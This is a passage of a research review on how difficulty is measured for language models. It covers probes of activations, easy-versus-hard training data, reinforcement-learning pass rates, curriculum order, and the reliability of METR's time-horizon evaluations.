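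The correlations were much lower when Ballon and colleagues measured difficulty by examinees' results. On almost the same set of Cambridge reading questions that Li and colleagues used, the comparisons reached rank correlations of 0.51 with o3 and 0.56 with Gemini, only slightly above the 0.49 for GPT-4.1's direct ratings. On mathematics questions from an Indian university entrance exam, they reached 0.16 and 0.32, but these figures are imprecise because there were only 34 questions. A model can apparently reproduce a competition's reputation for difficulty much better than it can predict which exam questions people will get wrong.

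Random mistakes in the comparisons have little effect on pairwise scores. Reversing 10% of the comparisons lowered the Pearson correlation with the original scores by less than 6%, because each problem's score depends on many comparisons. A consistent mistake, such as always judging the problem with more advanced vocabulary to be harder, would not average out.

### Predicting its own failures

The same experiment gives some evidence on whether a model's judgements of difficulty match its own errors. o3 answered 16.5% of the algebra problems wrongly, and its comparison scores had a rank correlation of 0.25 with these failures. With so few failures, even a perfect ordering would have a correlation of only about 0.64. A correlation of 0.25 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.69, where guessing gives 0.5. So o3's judgements predict its failures better than guessing, but they follow the competition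 labels more closely.

Li and colleagues found weaker evidence of this ability. They checked whether each model had given higher difficulty ratings to the exam questions it later got wrong, and the AUROC averaged only 0.56, with GPT-5 the highest at 0.67. The researchers conclude that the models can't predict their own limitations, but the test doesn't quite support that. The models rated how difficult the questions were in general, with the correct answers in front of them, and weren't asked whether they would fail. Li and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models given suitable prompts estimated their probability of being correct, and larger models did so more accurately.

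In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) divided 1,000 MMLU questions into groups of four, told each model to sort every group by how hard the questions would be for that model, and then had it answer the questions separately. The true order puts questions the model answers correctly before those it gets wrong, and sorts questions with the same outcome by the number of tokens the model used. Larger models put about 70% of pairs in the right order and smaller ones about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Models with extended reasoning (68.3%) did no better than their counterparts without it (68.7%).

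This score depends mostly on length. The reasoning models answered 88.2% of the questions correctly, so if their errors were independent, only about 21% of pairs would contain one right and one wrong answer, and the rest would be ranked by token count. A model could therefore recognise its likely failures fairly well and still get a mediocre score because it can't predict how much it will write. Ezra and colleagues also counted badly formatted rankings as wrong, and smaller models produced more of them.

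### Reading difficulty from activations

A model may hold information that its stated ratings don't use. When it reads a question, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A linear probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to these numbers from outside, leaving the model unchanged. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, write it as

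ŷ = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and ŷ is the predicted difficulty. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products, and adds b. With activations of 0.2, −1 and 0.5, weights of 2, −1 and 1, and b = 0, the prediction is 0.4 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.9. Real probes use thousands of activations. Researchers choose the weights that minimise the squared error on questions with known difficulty, then test the probe on other questions. If it predicts their difficulty well, the activations contain information about difficulty, but the model may not use that information.

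*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) fitted probes to 60 models, using activations from after the question but before the model had written anything. The best probes reached rank correlations with the *Easy2Hard-Bench* difficulty labels of 0.88 on AMC competition problems and 0.81 on programming contest problems, where the labels are based on people's results. On GSM8K, where the labels are based on language models' results, the best probe reached only 0.58. Model size made little difference on the AMC problems, where even the probe for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters reached 0.83.

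Lugoloobi and Russell infer that models represent difficulty for people better than difficulty for models. Their comparison can't establish this, because the labels for human difficulty belong to competition problems and the labels for model difficulty belong to GSM8K. The competition problems range from contests for younger pupils to invitational ones, whereas GSM8K contains only school arithmetic. This narrower range could weaken the correlation for GSM8K even if models represented both kinds of difficulty equally well. The vocabulary of competition problems may also indicate their level, while most arithmetic word problems use similar everyday language.

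### Changing the activations

If the weights w point from "easy" to "hard", adding a multiple of them to the activations, which is called steering, should push the model towards one or the other. Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B while it solved 500 competition problems. Steering towards "easy" made its answers shorter and more accurate at every level of predicted difficulty, and the model wrote more Python code. Steering towards "hard" mostly lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems. In one example, the unsteered model repeated a meaningless word until it reached its length limit, while the model steered towards "easy" found the correct answer, 64.

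A direction fitted to difficulty may also carry information about length, style or the use of code, and any of these could explain why the steered model improved. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the model treated the problems as easier. The experiment also covers only one small model.

To find which parts of the network track difficulty, Lee and colleagues fitted a probe to predict the difficulty levels in DeepMath. They then measured how much each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) in the final layer contributed to the prediction. In Qwen2.5-7B, four heads responded more to easy problems and four others to hard ones. Strengthening the "hard" heads and weakening the "easy" ones raised the predicted difficulty of level-3 problems from 2.7 to 3.8. This increase was nearly guaranteed, because they had used the same probe to choose the heads.

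They therefore repeated the test with a probe trained on separate data, and the results were mixed. In Qwen, adjusting the chosen heads to make problems look easier lowered the prediction by 0.135, but adjusting random heads lowered it by 0.370. In a DeepSeek model, the chosen heads lowered it by 0.653 and random ones by only 0.073. When the researchers adjusted the DeepSeek model to make problems look harder, the chosen heads raised the prediction by 0.379, but a comparison set of equally active heads raised it by 0.833. The activations may contain information about difficulty even if no few identifiable heads are responsible for it.

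### Probes during reinforcement learning

Training changes the activations, so Lugoloobi and Russell also tracked the probes during reinforcement learning with a version of GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 8,890 competition problems and fitted new probes after every step. The model's accuracy on the 500 test problems rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. Probes for the human AMC labels stayed stable or improved, while probes for the model-based GSM8K labels got worse in many layers, by up to half. After they removed the overall trend during training, the model tended to be more accurate at steps where the AMC probes were better, and slightly less accurate at steps where the GSM8K probes were better.

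They conclude that human labels capture a stable kind of difficulty that reinforcement learning strengthens, and that labels based on models' results become misaligned as models improve. The same confound applies here, because the model trained on competition problems, which resemble the AMC questions more than they resemble GSM8K's word problems. The difference could therefore come from the type of question rather than the type of label. The result also comes from a single run, and a different random seed might have changed it.

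### Both kinds of difficulty on the same questions

The later paper *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) removes the confound by using both labels on the AMC problems. It fits one set of probes to the human labels and another to each model's own success rate. GPT-OSS-20B attempted the problems at three levels of reasoning effort. For comparison, the paper also makes the same predictions from word frequencies alone. The table shows rank correlations on test questions.

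| Prediction | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS, low effort | GPT-OSS, medium | GPT-OSS, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, from activations | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, from word frequencies | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's success rate, from activations | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's success rate, from word frequencies | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Human difficulty is still much easier to predict than the models' success rates, so different questions don't fully explain the earlier gap. Noise in the success rates contributes to the gap, since GPT-OSS made only five attempts per problem. But Qwen made 50, and its success rate was still harder to predict than human difficulty. The second row shows that much of what makes these problems hard for people is reflected in their vocabulary, so a probe could achieve high correlations mainly by detecting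 the topic and level of the contest.

As GPT-OSS reasoned for longer, its success became harder to predict from its activations, with the correlation falling from 0.58 to 0.40. The correlation for predictions from word frequencies, which don't use the activations, fell by almost the same amount. The decline may therefore come largely from the success rates, because a model that solves more problems has more ties at five out of five, which leaves less variation to predict.

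The correlation between human difficulty and the model difficulty predicted by the probe also fell, from about 0.65 at low effort to about 0.45 at high effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues interpret this as the two kinds of difficulty diverging further as the model reasons longer, which is plausible because extra reasoning helps a model solve problems that people find hard. But a less accurate probe would correlate less with human labels even if the underlying relation stayed the same, so the size of the divergence is uncertain. The probe predicted GPT-OSS's failures more accurately than the human labels did at all three effort levels, which is better evidence that the two kinds of difficulty differ.

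Even imperfect predictions can save money. The researchers built a router that sends each question to the model i with the highest value of

p̂ᵢ − λcᵢ

where p̂ᵢ is the probe's estimate of that model's chance of success, cᵢ is the model's cost, and λ sets how much cost matters. The choice was among two small models and GPT-OSS at its three effort levels. On the MATH benchmark, the router matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS at high effort for about 70% less money. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where more of the questions need the expensive setting, it matched the best accuracy for 37% less.

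## Does the choice of measure change what training on easy or hard problems achieves?

Developers also rank questions by difficulty to decide which ones to train a model on. Two studies reached nearly opposite conclusions about this choice. One found that training on easy questions prepares a model for hard ones almost as well as training on hard questions does. The other found that training mostly helps with questions about as hard as the ones in training. The studies measured difficulty differently, but they also used different training methods, models and baselines, so the choice of measure may not explain the disagreement.

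### Easy training questions, hard test questions

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) used seven measures of difficulty in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. Six were human-based: school grade, expert rating, type of thinking required, question length, answer length and number of steps. The seventh was based on the loss of smaller language models. The measures correlated only weakly with one another, but accuracy generally fell as difficulty rose on each measure.

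The researchers split questions into easy, medium and hard. For GSM8K, easy meant two or three steps and hard meant six or more. They then gave a model either easy or hard examples and tested it on hard questions. Their main model was Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, and "training" often meant putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. They compared the results using a ratio called the supervision gap recovered:

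(Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

The ratio compares two gains in accuracy on hard test questions over using no examples, dividing the gain from easy examples by the gain from hard ones. If accuracy is 50% with no examples, 58% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, the ratio is 8/10, so easy examples provide 80% of the gain that hard ones do. In the main experiments, the ratio was between about 70% and 100%.

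This mattered for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a model on tasks whose answers people can't reliably check. Experts make many mistakes when they label very specialised science questions, and their time is expensive. If easy questions teach a model nearly as much as hard ones, developers can train it on answers that people can check. Hase and colleagues found that easy data could even work better. On MMLU, for example, training on easy data with 10% wrong labels gave better results on hard questions than training on hard data with 20% wrong labels.

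Some of the estimates are very uncertain. For ARC questions sorted by school grade, the ratio was 96%, give or take 10 points. For StrategyQA, a set of trivia questions that require combining facts, it was 72%, give or take 93 points, which is compatible with no benefit from easy examples. The hard test questions had known answers, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen on problems that nobody can solve.

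### Ten levels of difficulty

Kordi and colleagues divided each of their six main benchmarks into ten equal bins by Rasch difficulty, which they had estimated from thousands of models. They trained a model on one bin, tested it on the other nine, and repeated this for every bin. They used seven Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, all already trained to follow instructions.

The gains were mostly in bins close to the training bin. On MMLU-Pro, a Qwen model trained on the easiest bin improved on other easy questions, but not on those from about the middle of the scale upward. On BBH, training on the hardest bins made the same model worse on easy questions than before training. Scores on ARC hardly changed in either direction. On GSM8K, the gains spread to more bins for the Qwen models but mostly not for the Llama models.

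Kordi and colleagues conclude that training on only easy or only hard data does not produce consistent improvement across the whole range of difficulty. They suggest that earlier studies overestimated how far training carries over to other difficulty levels, partly because those studies used human-based measures of difficulty.

### How much does the measure explain?

A measure that is only weakly related to difficulty for the model would make easy and hard training data look interchangeable. Suppose that training only on questions that are easy for the model raises its accuracy on a hard test by 10 points, and training only on hard ones raises it by 20, so easy data achieves 50% of the gain from hard data. If a human label matches difficulty for the model only 60% of the time, the "easy" set is 60% easy and 40% hard, and the "hard" set is the reverse. If the gains from mixed sets fall proportionally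 in between, the two sets produce gains of 14 and 16 points, and the ratio rises to 88% solely because of the labels.

This could explain part of the conflict, but Hase and colleagues also found high ratios with their loss-based measure. That measure came from models with about 7 billion parameters, so it may not have reflected difficulty well for a model ten times as large. Still, the high ratios suggest that replacing human labels with model-based ones is not enough to reverse the result.

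Bin width doesn't seem to fully explain the difference in results either. For question length, answer length and loss, Hase and colleagues called the lowest 30% of questions easy and the highest 30% hard. This put the average easy question at the 15th percentile and the average hard one at the 85th, a gap of 70 points. On MMLU-Pro, Kordi and colleagues saw the benefit disappear at a gap of only about 50 points. Narrow bins make a gradual decline easier to see, and Hase and colleagues also found one when they widened the gap. For college science questions, the ratio fell from 74% with eighth-grade examples to 57% with third-grade examples.

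The training methods differed more. Examples in a prompt leave a model's parameters unchanged, so they can't do lasting damage. Kordi and colleagues instead adjusted all the parameters and made five passes through each bin. Hase and colleagues also fine-tuned a small set of added parameters on 160 examples. There, the ratio stayed above 70% on three datasets but was lower on GSM8K, even though the measure and the split were the same as before.

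Fine-tuning can also reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to difficulty. When Kordi and colleagues trained models on the solutions supplied with MATH, every model got worse. They replaced those solutions with correct ones the models wrote. Any problems the models never solved presumably kept their original solutions, and most would be in the hardest bins. Training on these bins could then look harmful partly because of how the solutions were written.

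The baseline probably matters a lot. Suppose a model reaches 69% on hard questions after training on easy data and 71% after training on hard data. If it started at 50%, easy data recovered 19 of the 21 points gained from hard data, or 90%. If it started at 70%, easy data lowered its score by one point while hard data raised it by one, so the ratio is −100%. Hase and colleagues mainly used a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions. It scored only 4.8% on GSM8K without examples and 56.2% with eight examples of mixed difficulty. Much of that gain may have come from seeing any worked examples, whatever their difficulty. The models that Kordi and colleagues used already knew how to answer such questions, so training had less room to raise their scores and more room to lower them.

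To check whether examples only taught the answer format, Hase and colleagues used trivially simple examples in the right format and found that accuracy still depended on how hard the examples were. They ran this check on MMLU and StrategyQA but not on GSM8K, where the baseline was lowest.

The two studies also make different comparisons. Hase and colleagues compare easy training with hard training, while Kordi and colleagues compare each kind of training with none. The ratio used in the first study can't be calculated from the second study's results, because Kordi and colleagues never test a model on new questions from the bin it was trained on. Repeating the ten-bin experiment with the same questions sorted by school grade or number of steps would help isolate the effect of the measure. An earlier result suggests that the outcome might not change much. According to Kordi and colleagues'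 summary, Ding and colleagues based some of their difficulty labels on people's results and also found that fine-tuning helped most on questions about as hard as the training questions.

### Why reinforcement learning favours middling pass rates

Both studies trained models on worked answers, so a model can imitate the solution to a hard question even if it could never have found it. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so a question it never solves has no correct attempt to reinforce. The pass rate is therefore a natural measure of how useful a question is for reinforcement learning.

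Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If the pass rate is p, the average reward is also p. A correct attempt is 1 − p above the average and happens with probability p, while a wrong one is p below the average and happens with probability 1 − p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variance of the rewards is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and it is zero when the model always succeeds or always fails. *Prompt replay* (2026) links this variance to learning. For a small training step, the expected improvement is roughly proportional to the squared size of the gradient, which sets the direction and strength of the change to the parameters. One part of that squared size is the variance of the rewards. The argument assumes that the other part, which reflects how sensitive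 the model's text is to its parameters, is unrelated to the rewards. This may be false if, for example, a rare correct solution contains an unusually useful idea.

GRPO changes the calculation because it divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. As *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) explains, the distances for a group of G attempts then add up, ignoring signs, to

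2G√(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of correct attempts in the group. With eight attempts, the total is 8 when four are correct and 5.3 when only one is. The peak is still at 50%, but the weight falls more slowly on either side.

Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, give the probability that all the attempts in a group agree, which leaves no learning signal, as

p^G + (1 − p)^G

The table shows all three quantities. The second and third columns are percentages of the value at a pass rate of 50%, and the third assumes a large group.

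| Pass rate | Reward variance | Weight in GRPO | Groups of 8 with no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 64% | 80% | 17% |
| 10% | 36% | 60% | 43% |
| 5% | 19% | 44% | 66% |
| 1% | 4% | 20% | 92% |

The figures for easy questions mirror these, so a pass rate of 95% gives the same values as 5%. Larger groups help, since at a pass rate of 5% only 44% of groups of 16 have no signal, but they can't help with questions the model never solves. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 MATH problems on which 512 attempts by a small model all had the same outcome. When the researchers trained the model on these problems, the learning signal vanished, leaving mainly a separate term in the training formula that keeps the model close to its original version.

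Mahrooghi and colleagues tested the preference for medium-difficulty questions on a collection of over 3 million mathematics problems. A small second model read each candidate question and predicted the standard deviation of the rewards, and training mostly used the questions with the highest predictions. After the same number of training steps, all five models they trained were more accurate than with ordinary GRPO. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, reached 52.6% instead of 48.3%.

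The same experiment included an earlier method that predicts the pass rate itself and selects questions near a target. It did worse than ordinary GRPO for four of the five models. Both methods are meant to avoid questions that are too easy or too hard, so the benefit depends on how well a method estimates difficulty and on which difficulty it targets. Mahrooghi and colleagues also describe their theory as simplified, because the size of an update depends on how the correct solutions differ from the incorrect ones, which the pass rate doesn't measure.

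### Training on the hardest tenth

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, seem to contradict this argument. They measured each question's pass rate on the original model, then trained the model with GRPO on the hardest 10% of questions, the easiest 10%, the 10% near the median, or a random 10%. The table shows the gain in GSM8K accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Easiest | Medium | Hardest | Random |
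|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |

Training on the hardest questions produced the largest gain for every model, but only 1 to 5 points more than a random sample did. So the clearest result is that the easiest questions are a poor choice for the three stronger models.

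At the start, the hardest tenth of the questions probably had no successes in the five attempts used to measure them, because in a related experiment with three models, over a third of the GSM8K questions had pass rates below 25%. Some of the hardest tenth were probably still solvable, since a model will fail all five attempts 59% of the time on a question with a true pass rate of 10%.

The pass rate also changes during training. The variance argument is about the next update, but Pikus and colleagues chose their questions once, before up to 1,000 training steps. A question that starts at 10% can pass through the middle of the range as the model improves, while one that starts at 90% soon reaches 100% and stops being useful. Pikus and colleagues checked this by measuring the share of training steps at which a group contained both correct and wrong attempts. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, it was 34%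 with the hardest questions, 25% with medium ones and 4% with the easiest.

Llama-3.1-8B fits this explanation. It started out weaker on GSM8K, so even its easiest questions gave mixed results at 21% of steps, and the choice of questions made little difference. But the share of mixed groups doesn't fully explain the gains. For Qwen3-4B, random questions gave mixed results less often than medium ones but led to a larger gain.

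There is only weak evidence that training on the hardest questions also prepares a model for a much harder test. In the best example, Qwen3-4B solved six of 15 AIME problems (40%) within eight attempts each after this training, compared with five (33%) before it.

"Hardest" here means hardest for a particular model within a set of school arithmetic problems. The hardest tenth of an olympiad collection could include many problems with a true pass rate near zero, and training on them would waste most of the attempts. A human rating couldn't distinguish these two situations, because it doesn't depend on the model.

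### One set of questions in different orders

Curriculum training usually keeps all the questions and changes only their order. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, fine-tuned three base models on the same 20,000 mathematics problems, sorted from easy to hard or from hard to easy by several measures. A large Qwen model rated each problem on its number of steps, the complexity of its symbols and how hard it was to understand. Other measures came from the model being trained, including its perplexity and the entropy of its predictions, which is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens.

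These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, where training in random order gave 62.5%:

| Measure | Easy first | Hard first |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 60.4% | 70.9% |
| Symbol complexity | 65.0% | 64.9% |
| Difficulty of understanding | 57.3% | 62.9% |
| Perplexity | 65.4% | 60.2% |
| Entropy per token | 70.1% | 56.8% |

Starting with hard problems works better when difficulty is measured by number of steps, but starting with easy ones works better when it is measured by entropy. The model, problems and test are the same in both cases, so a developer who had tried only one measure would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about curriculum training.

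Not all the differences are reliable. Each test had 512 problems, so an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 2 points, and training adds random variation. The entropy result looks fragile. When Jia and colleagues sorted the problems into only three groups and shuffled the problems within each group, the difference between the two directions shrank from 13 points to 1. For number of steps, starting with the hardest group was still almost 6 points better.

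The better order also depended on the benchmark. When difficulty was measured by number of steps, all three models did better on GSM8K if they trained on hard problems first, but two of them did better on the harder MATH benchmark if they started with easy ones. Jia and colleagues conclude that no order is best everywhere.

They also trained Llama on one third of the problems at a time. For most of the measures, including pass rate and perplexity, the middle third tended to give the best results. The variance of rewards, which is the argument for middling pass rates, can't explain this, because this training imitates worked solutions and uses no rewards. Entropy was again an exception, as problems with high entropy helped most on the easier tests and those with low entropy helped most on the harder ones.

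### Sorting by steps or by success rate

*Ladders of Thought* compares two measures directly and finds a larger difference. It uses a language model to write easier versions of GSM8K problems by replacing some of the given facts with a conclusion that follows from them. Each rewrite is meant to remove one step, and the rewriting continues until the answer is obvious. This turned about 7,400 problems into 32,600. The problems are grouped by number of steps, and during training a scheduler favours the groups on which the model is improving fastest.

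The researchers regrouped the problems by how often Qwen2.5-7B solved them. Problems with fewer steps had higher success rates, so the two measures partly agreed. The researchers then trained the same model with each grouping. The table also shows results from ordinary training on the original problems. Accuracy is the share of problems with at least one correct answer in five attempts.

| Test | Grouped by steps | Grouped by success rate | Original problems only |
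|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.6% | 63.7% | 73.8% |
| ASDiv | 74.9% | 57.8% | 77.7% |
| AddSub | 70.6% | 64.2% | 50.5% |
| MultiArith | 98.9% | 59.4% | 98.3% |
| SVAMP | 71.6% | 46.5% | 60.5% |

Grouping problems by steps was better on all five arithmetic tests, while grouping them by success rate was worse than ordinary training on four. According to *Ladders of Thought*, this is because success rates reflect both a problem's structure and its superficial features, so the groups don't provide a balanced progression of reasoning.

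Step counts had an advantage in this experiment because the rewriting process was designed to lower the count one step at a time. On an ordinary benchmark, researchers would have to use step counts to compare problems that share neither a topic nor a method. The success rates were also fixed before training, so they became outdated as the model improved. The comparison covers only one model and doesn't test a success-rate grouping that is updated during training.

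The order of training also had a very different effect from the one Jia and colleagues found. In a separate experiment with a model of 1.3 billion parameters, training from problems with few steps to those with many gave an average accuracy of 40.9% on the five tests, compared with 37.6% for random order and 20.3% for many steps to few. The rewritten problems may be the reason. Nearly half of them take one step or none, and in some the answer is already in the question. A model that finishes its training on these may learn to copy an answer from the text, which would hurt it on real problems. Jia and colleagues' problems did not include such rewrites, so ending with the easy ones was less risky.

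## What can a test arranged from easy to hard show?

How developers sort questions affects what a model gains from training and can affect which of two models does better on a test. The result of a curriculum-style evaluation, in which questions run from easy to hard, is usually a single level, such as "graduate mathematics" or "two-hour tasks". Readers naturally infer that the model can do everything below that level, but this is true only if questions get harder for the model in the same order as they do on the scale. If they did, testers could skip most of the easy questions.

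### A ranking that reverses

Questions A to E can serve as a small test of this kind for models M and N. Suppose testers start with the easiest question, stop at the first one a model solves less than half the time, and count the questions before it.

| Order of questions | M's pass rates | N's pass rates | M clears | N clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By steps: A, B, C, D, E | 95%, 40% | 70%, 85%, 90%, 40% | 1 | 3 |
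| By human rating: A, C, D, E, B | 95%, 90%, 60%, 80%, 40% | 70%, 90%, 40% | 4 | 2 |

N beats M 3 to 1 when the questions are ordered by number of steps, but M beats N 4 to 2 when they are ordered by human rating, even though the models' abilities are the same in both tests. In the first test, M's failure on B ends the test, so M appears unable to solve C, D and E, though it solves them 90%, 60% and 80% of the time.

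Testers could instead ask every question and report the highest position at which a model passes. The ranking still reverses when the order changes, but in the opposite direction. M leads 5 to 3 when the questions are ordered by steps, because it passes E, and N leads 5 to 4 when they are ordered by human rating, because it passes B. Only the full set of results is the same in any order, with M passing four questions and N passing three.

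Real tests have many questions at each level, so the average success rate may fall steadily from level to level even if the order is wrong for part of the test. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), models averaged 60% on French trivia questions at beginner level, 52% at the middle level and 48% at expert level. On the topics that models found hardest, the scores of five French speakers fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models stayed close to random guessing at every level. A model's average at beginner level is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on beginner questions about an unfamiliar topic.

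### Human time as the scale

The best-developed test of this kind comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. It orders tasks by how long they take a human expert. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

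1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's probability of success p to the task's length t.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's time horizon.

The curve has the same S-shape as the Rasch model, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty:

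ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α reflects the agent's ability, and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. At a 50% success rate, the log-odds are zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

GPT-5 provides a worked example. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, relays METR's figures of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These two points determine the curve. From 25 to 137 minutes is 2.45 doublings, over which the log-odds fall from ln 4 = 1.39 to zero, so β = 1.39/2.45 = 0.565. With t in minutes, α is 4.01. The curve then predicts these success rates:

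| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes | 36% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

Although GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours, the curve predicts that it will fail a third of one-hour tasks. It may also succeed on some tasks that take a full working day.

A 50% success rate is an average over tasks near the horizon, so a model's success rate on any one of them may be far from 50%. On tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time predicts the average fairly well in this range, but it can't separate the tasks GPT-5 always solves from those it never solves.

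The choice of 50% can also affect how models rank. According to tdo, Grok 4 had a longer 50% horizon than o3 (1 hour 50 minutes against 1 hour 32 minutes). But o3 and Claude 4 Opus shared the longest 80% horizon before GPT-5, at 20 minutes, so Grok 4's must have been shorter. A model that fails some very short tasks gets a flatter curve, which lowers its 80% horizon much more than its 50% horizon.

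### METR's figures and its own caveats

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours and an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the test has few very long tasks and many of the times people would need for them are guesses. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

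Thomas Kwa, one of the main developers of the method, published a list of its limits on METR's website in January 2026. The first is that a horizon measures the amount of human work an AI can replace with a 50% chance of success, not how long the AI can work alone. The AI usually finishes much faster than a person would. Horizons also differ between fields. They are similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen.

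Kwa also warns that people can't necessarily hand a model every task shorter than its horizon, because some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. A 99% horizon would come closer to marking the length below which a model can do every task, but Kwa estimates that measuring it would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If faulty tasks kept every model's success rate at 98% or below, every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

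Even the 80% horizon depends on results at other task lengths, because the fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers. If a model improves only on long tasks, its curve becomes flatter, and its 80% horizon can fall although it does no worse on short tasks.

Kwa still defends the long-run trend, in which horizons doubled every six to seven months. The horizons of METR's models span several orders of magnitude, so a twofold error in one of them has little effect on the slope.

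### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

Critics have focused on the tasks that determine the newest results. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that only 14 tasks were in the range where models were improving in 2025, roughly one to four hours. Most were cybersecurity or machine-learning tasks, which developers already had reasons to train on, so progress on them may not carry over to other work.

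With 14 tasks, each one accounts for about 7 percentage points of the success rate. On GPT-5's curve, a rise from 50% to 57% at a given length corresponds to about half a doubling in task length. If the whole curve shifted that far, the horizon would rise by about 40%. But the curve is also fitted to results on shorter and longer tasks, so one extra success would raise the horizon by less. METR (2026) expanded its test in January 2026 but acknowledged that even the new version had relatively few tasks that the latest models failed.

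The human times are also uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's value instead. For the others, METR typically had about four attempts per task and used only the successful ones. If someone worked for six hours and failed, the task probably takes longer than six hours, but that attempt has no effect on the estimate.

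ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor multiplies every horizon by that factor too, so the ratio between two models' horizons stays the same.

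An error that grows with task length would affect the doubling time. Kwa acknowledges that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may also have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, a possible bias that can't be tested with the published data.

Some other definitions of a horizon are much more sensitive to human results. One uses the point where the model's success curve crosses the human one. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* takes its title from one result of this approach, a horizon of over 800,000 years. But if well-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's testers on the longest tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon under this definition would be 35.9 minutes.

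### Does human time track difficulty for a model?

Tasks that take humans longer are not necessarily harder for AI models, even if the human times are measured perfectly. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by fitting a Rasch-type statistical model to METR's results for 26 AI models. METR assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian let that amount vary, and their model predicted success on unfamiliar groups of tasks better than METR's by all 12 measures they used.

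Difficulty rose with the time humans needed over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs to improve much less to move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The most affected models, mostly from the GPT-4 era, had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

The finding casts less doubt on the overall trend. The same analysis gives each model an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into minutes. After rescaling, these scores almost coincide with METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's chart therefore seems to measure progress on these tasks well, though its conversion to human time is less reliable. Nguyen and Fithian caution that the relation could become flat or steep again for tasks longer than those in the current set.

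How long people take may be a worse measure of difficulty for other kinds of tasks. A METR study found a low correlation between human time and model success in understanding videos, and another group found the same for a wide range of workplace tasks. Kwa mentions a benchmark of freelance programming jobs in which a job's price, which should roughly follow the hours of work, had no correlation with a model's success.

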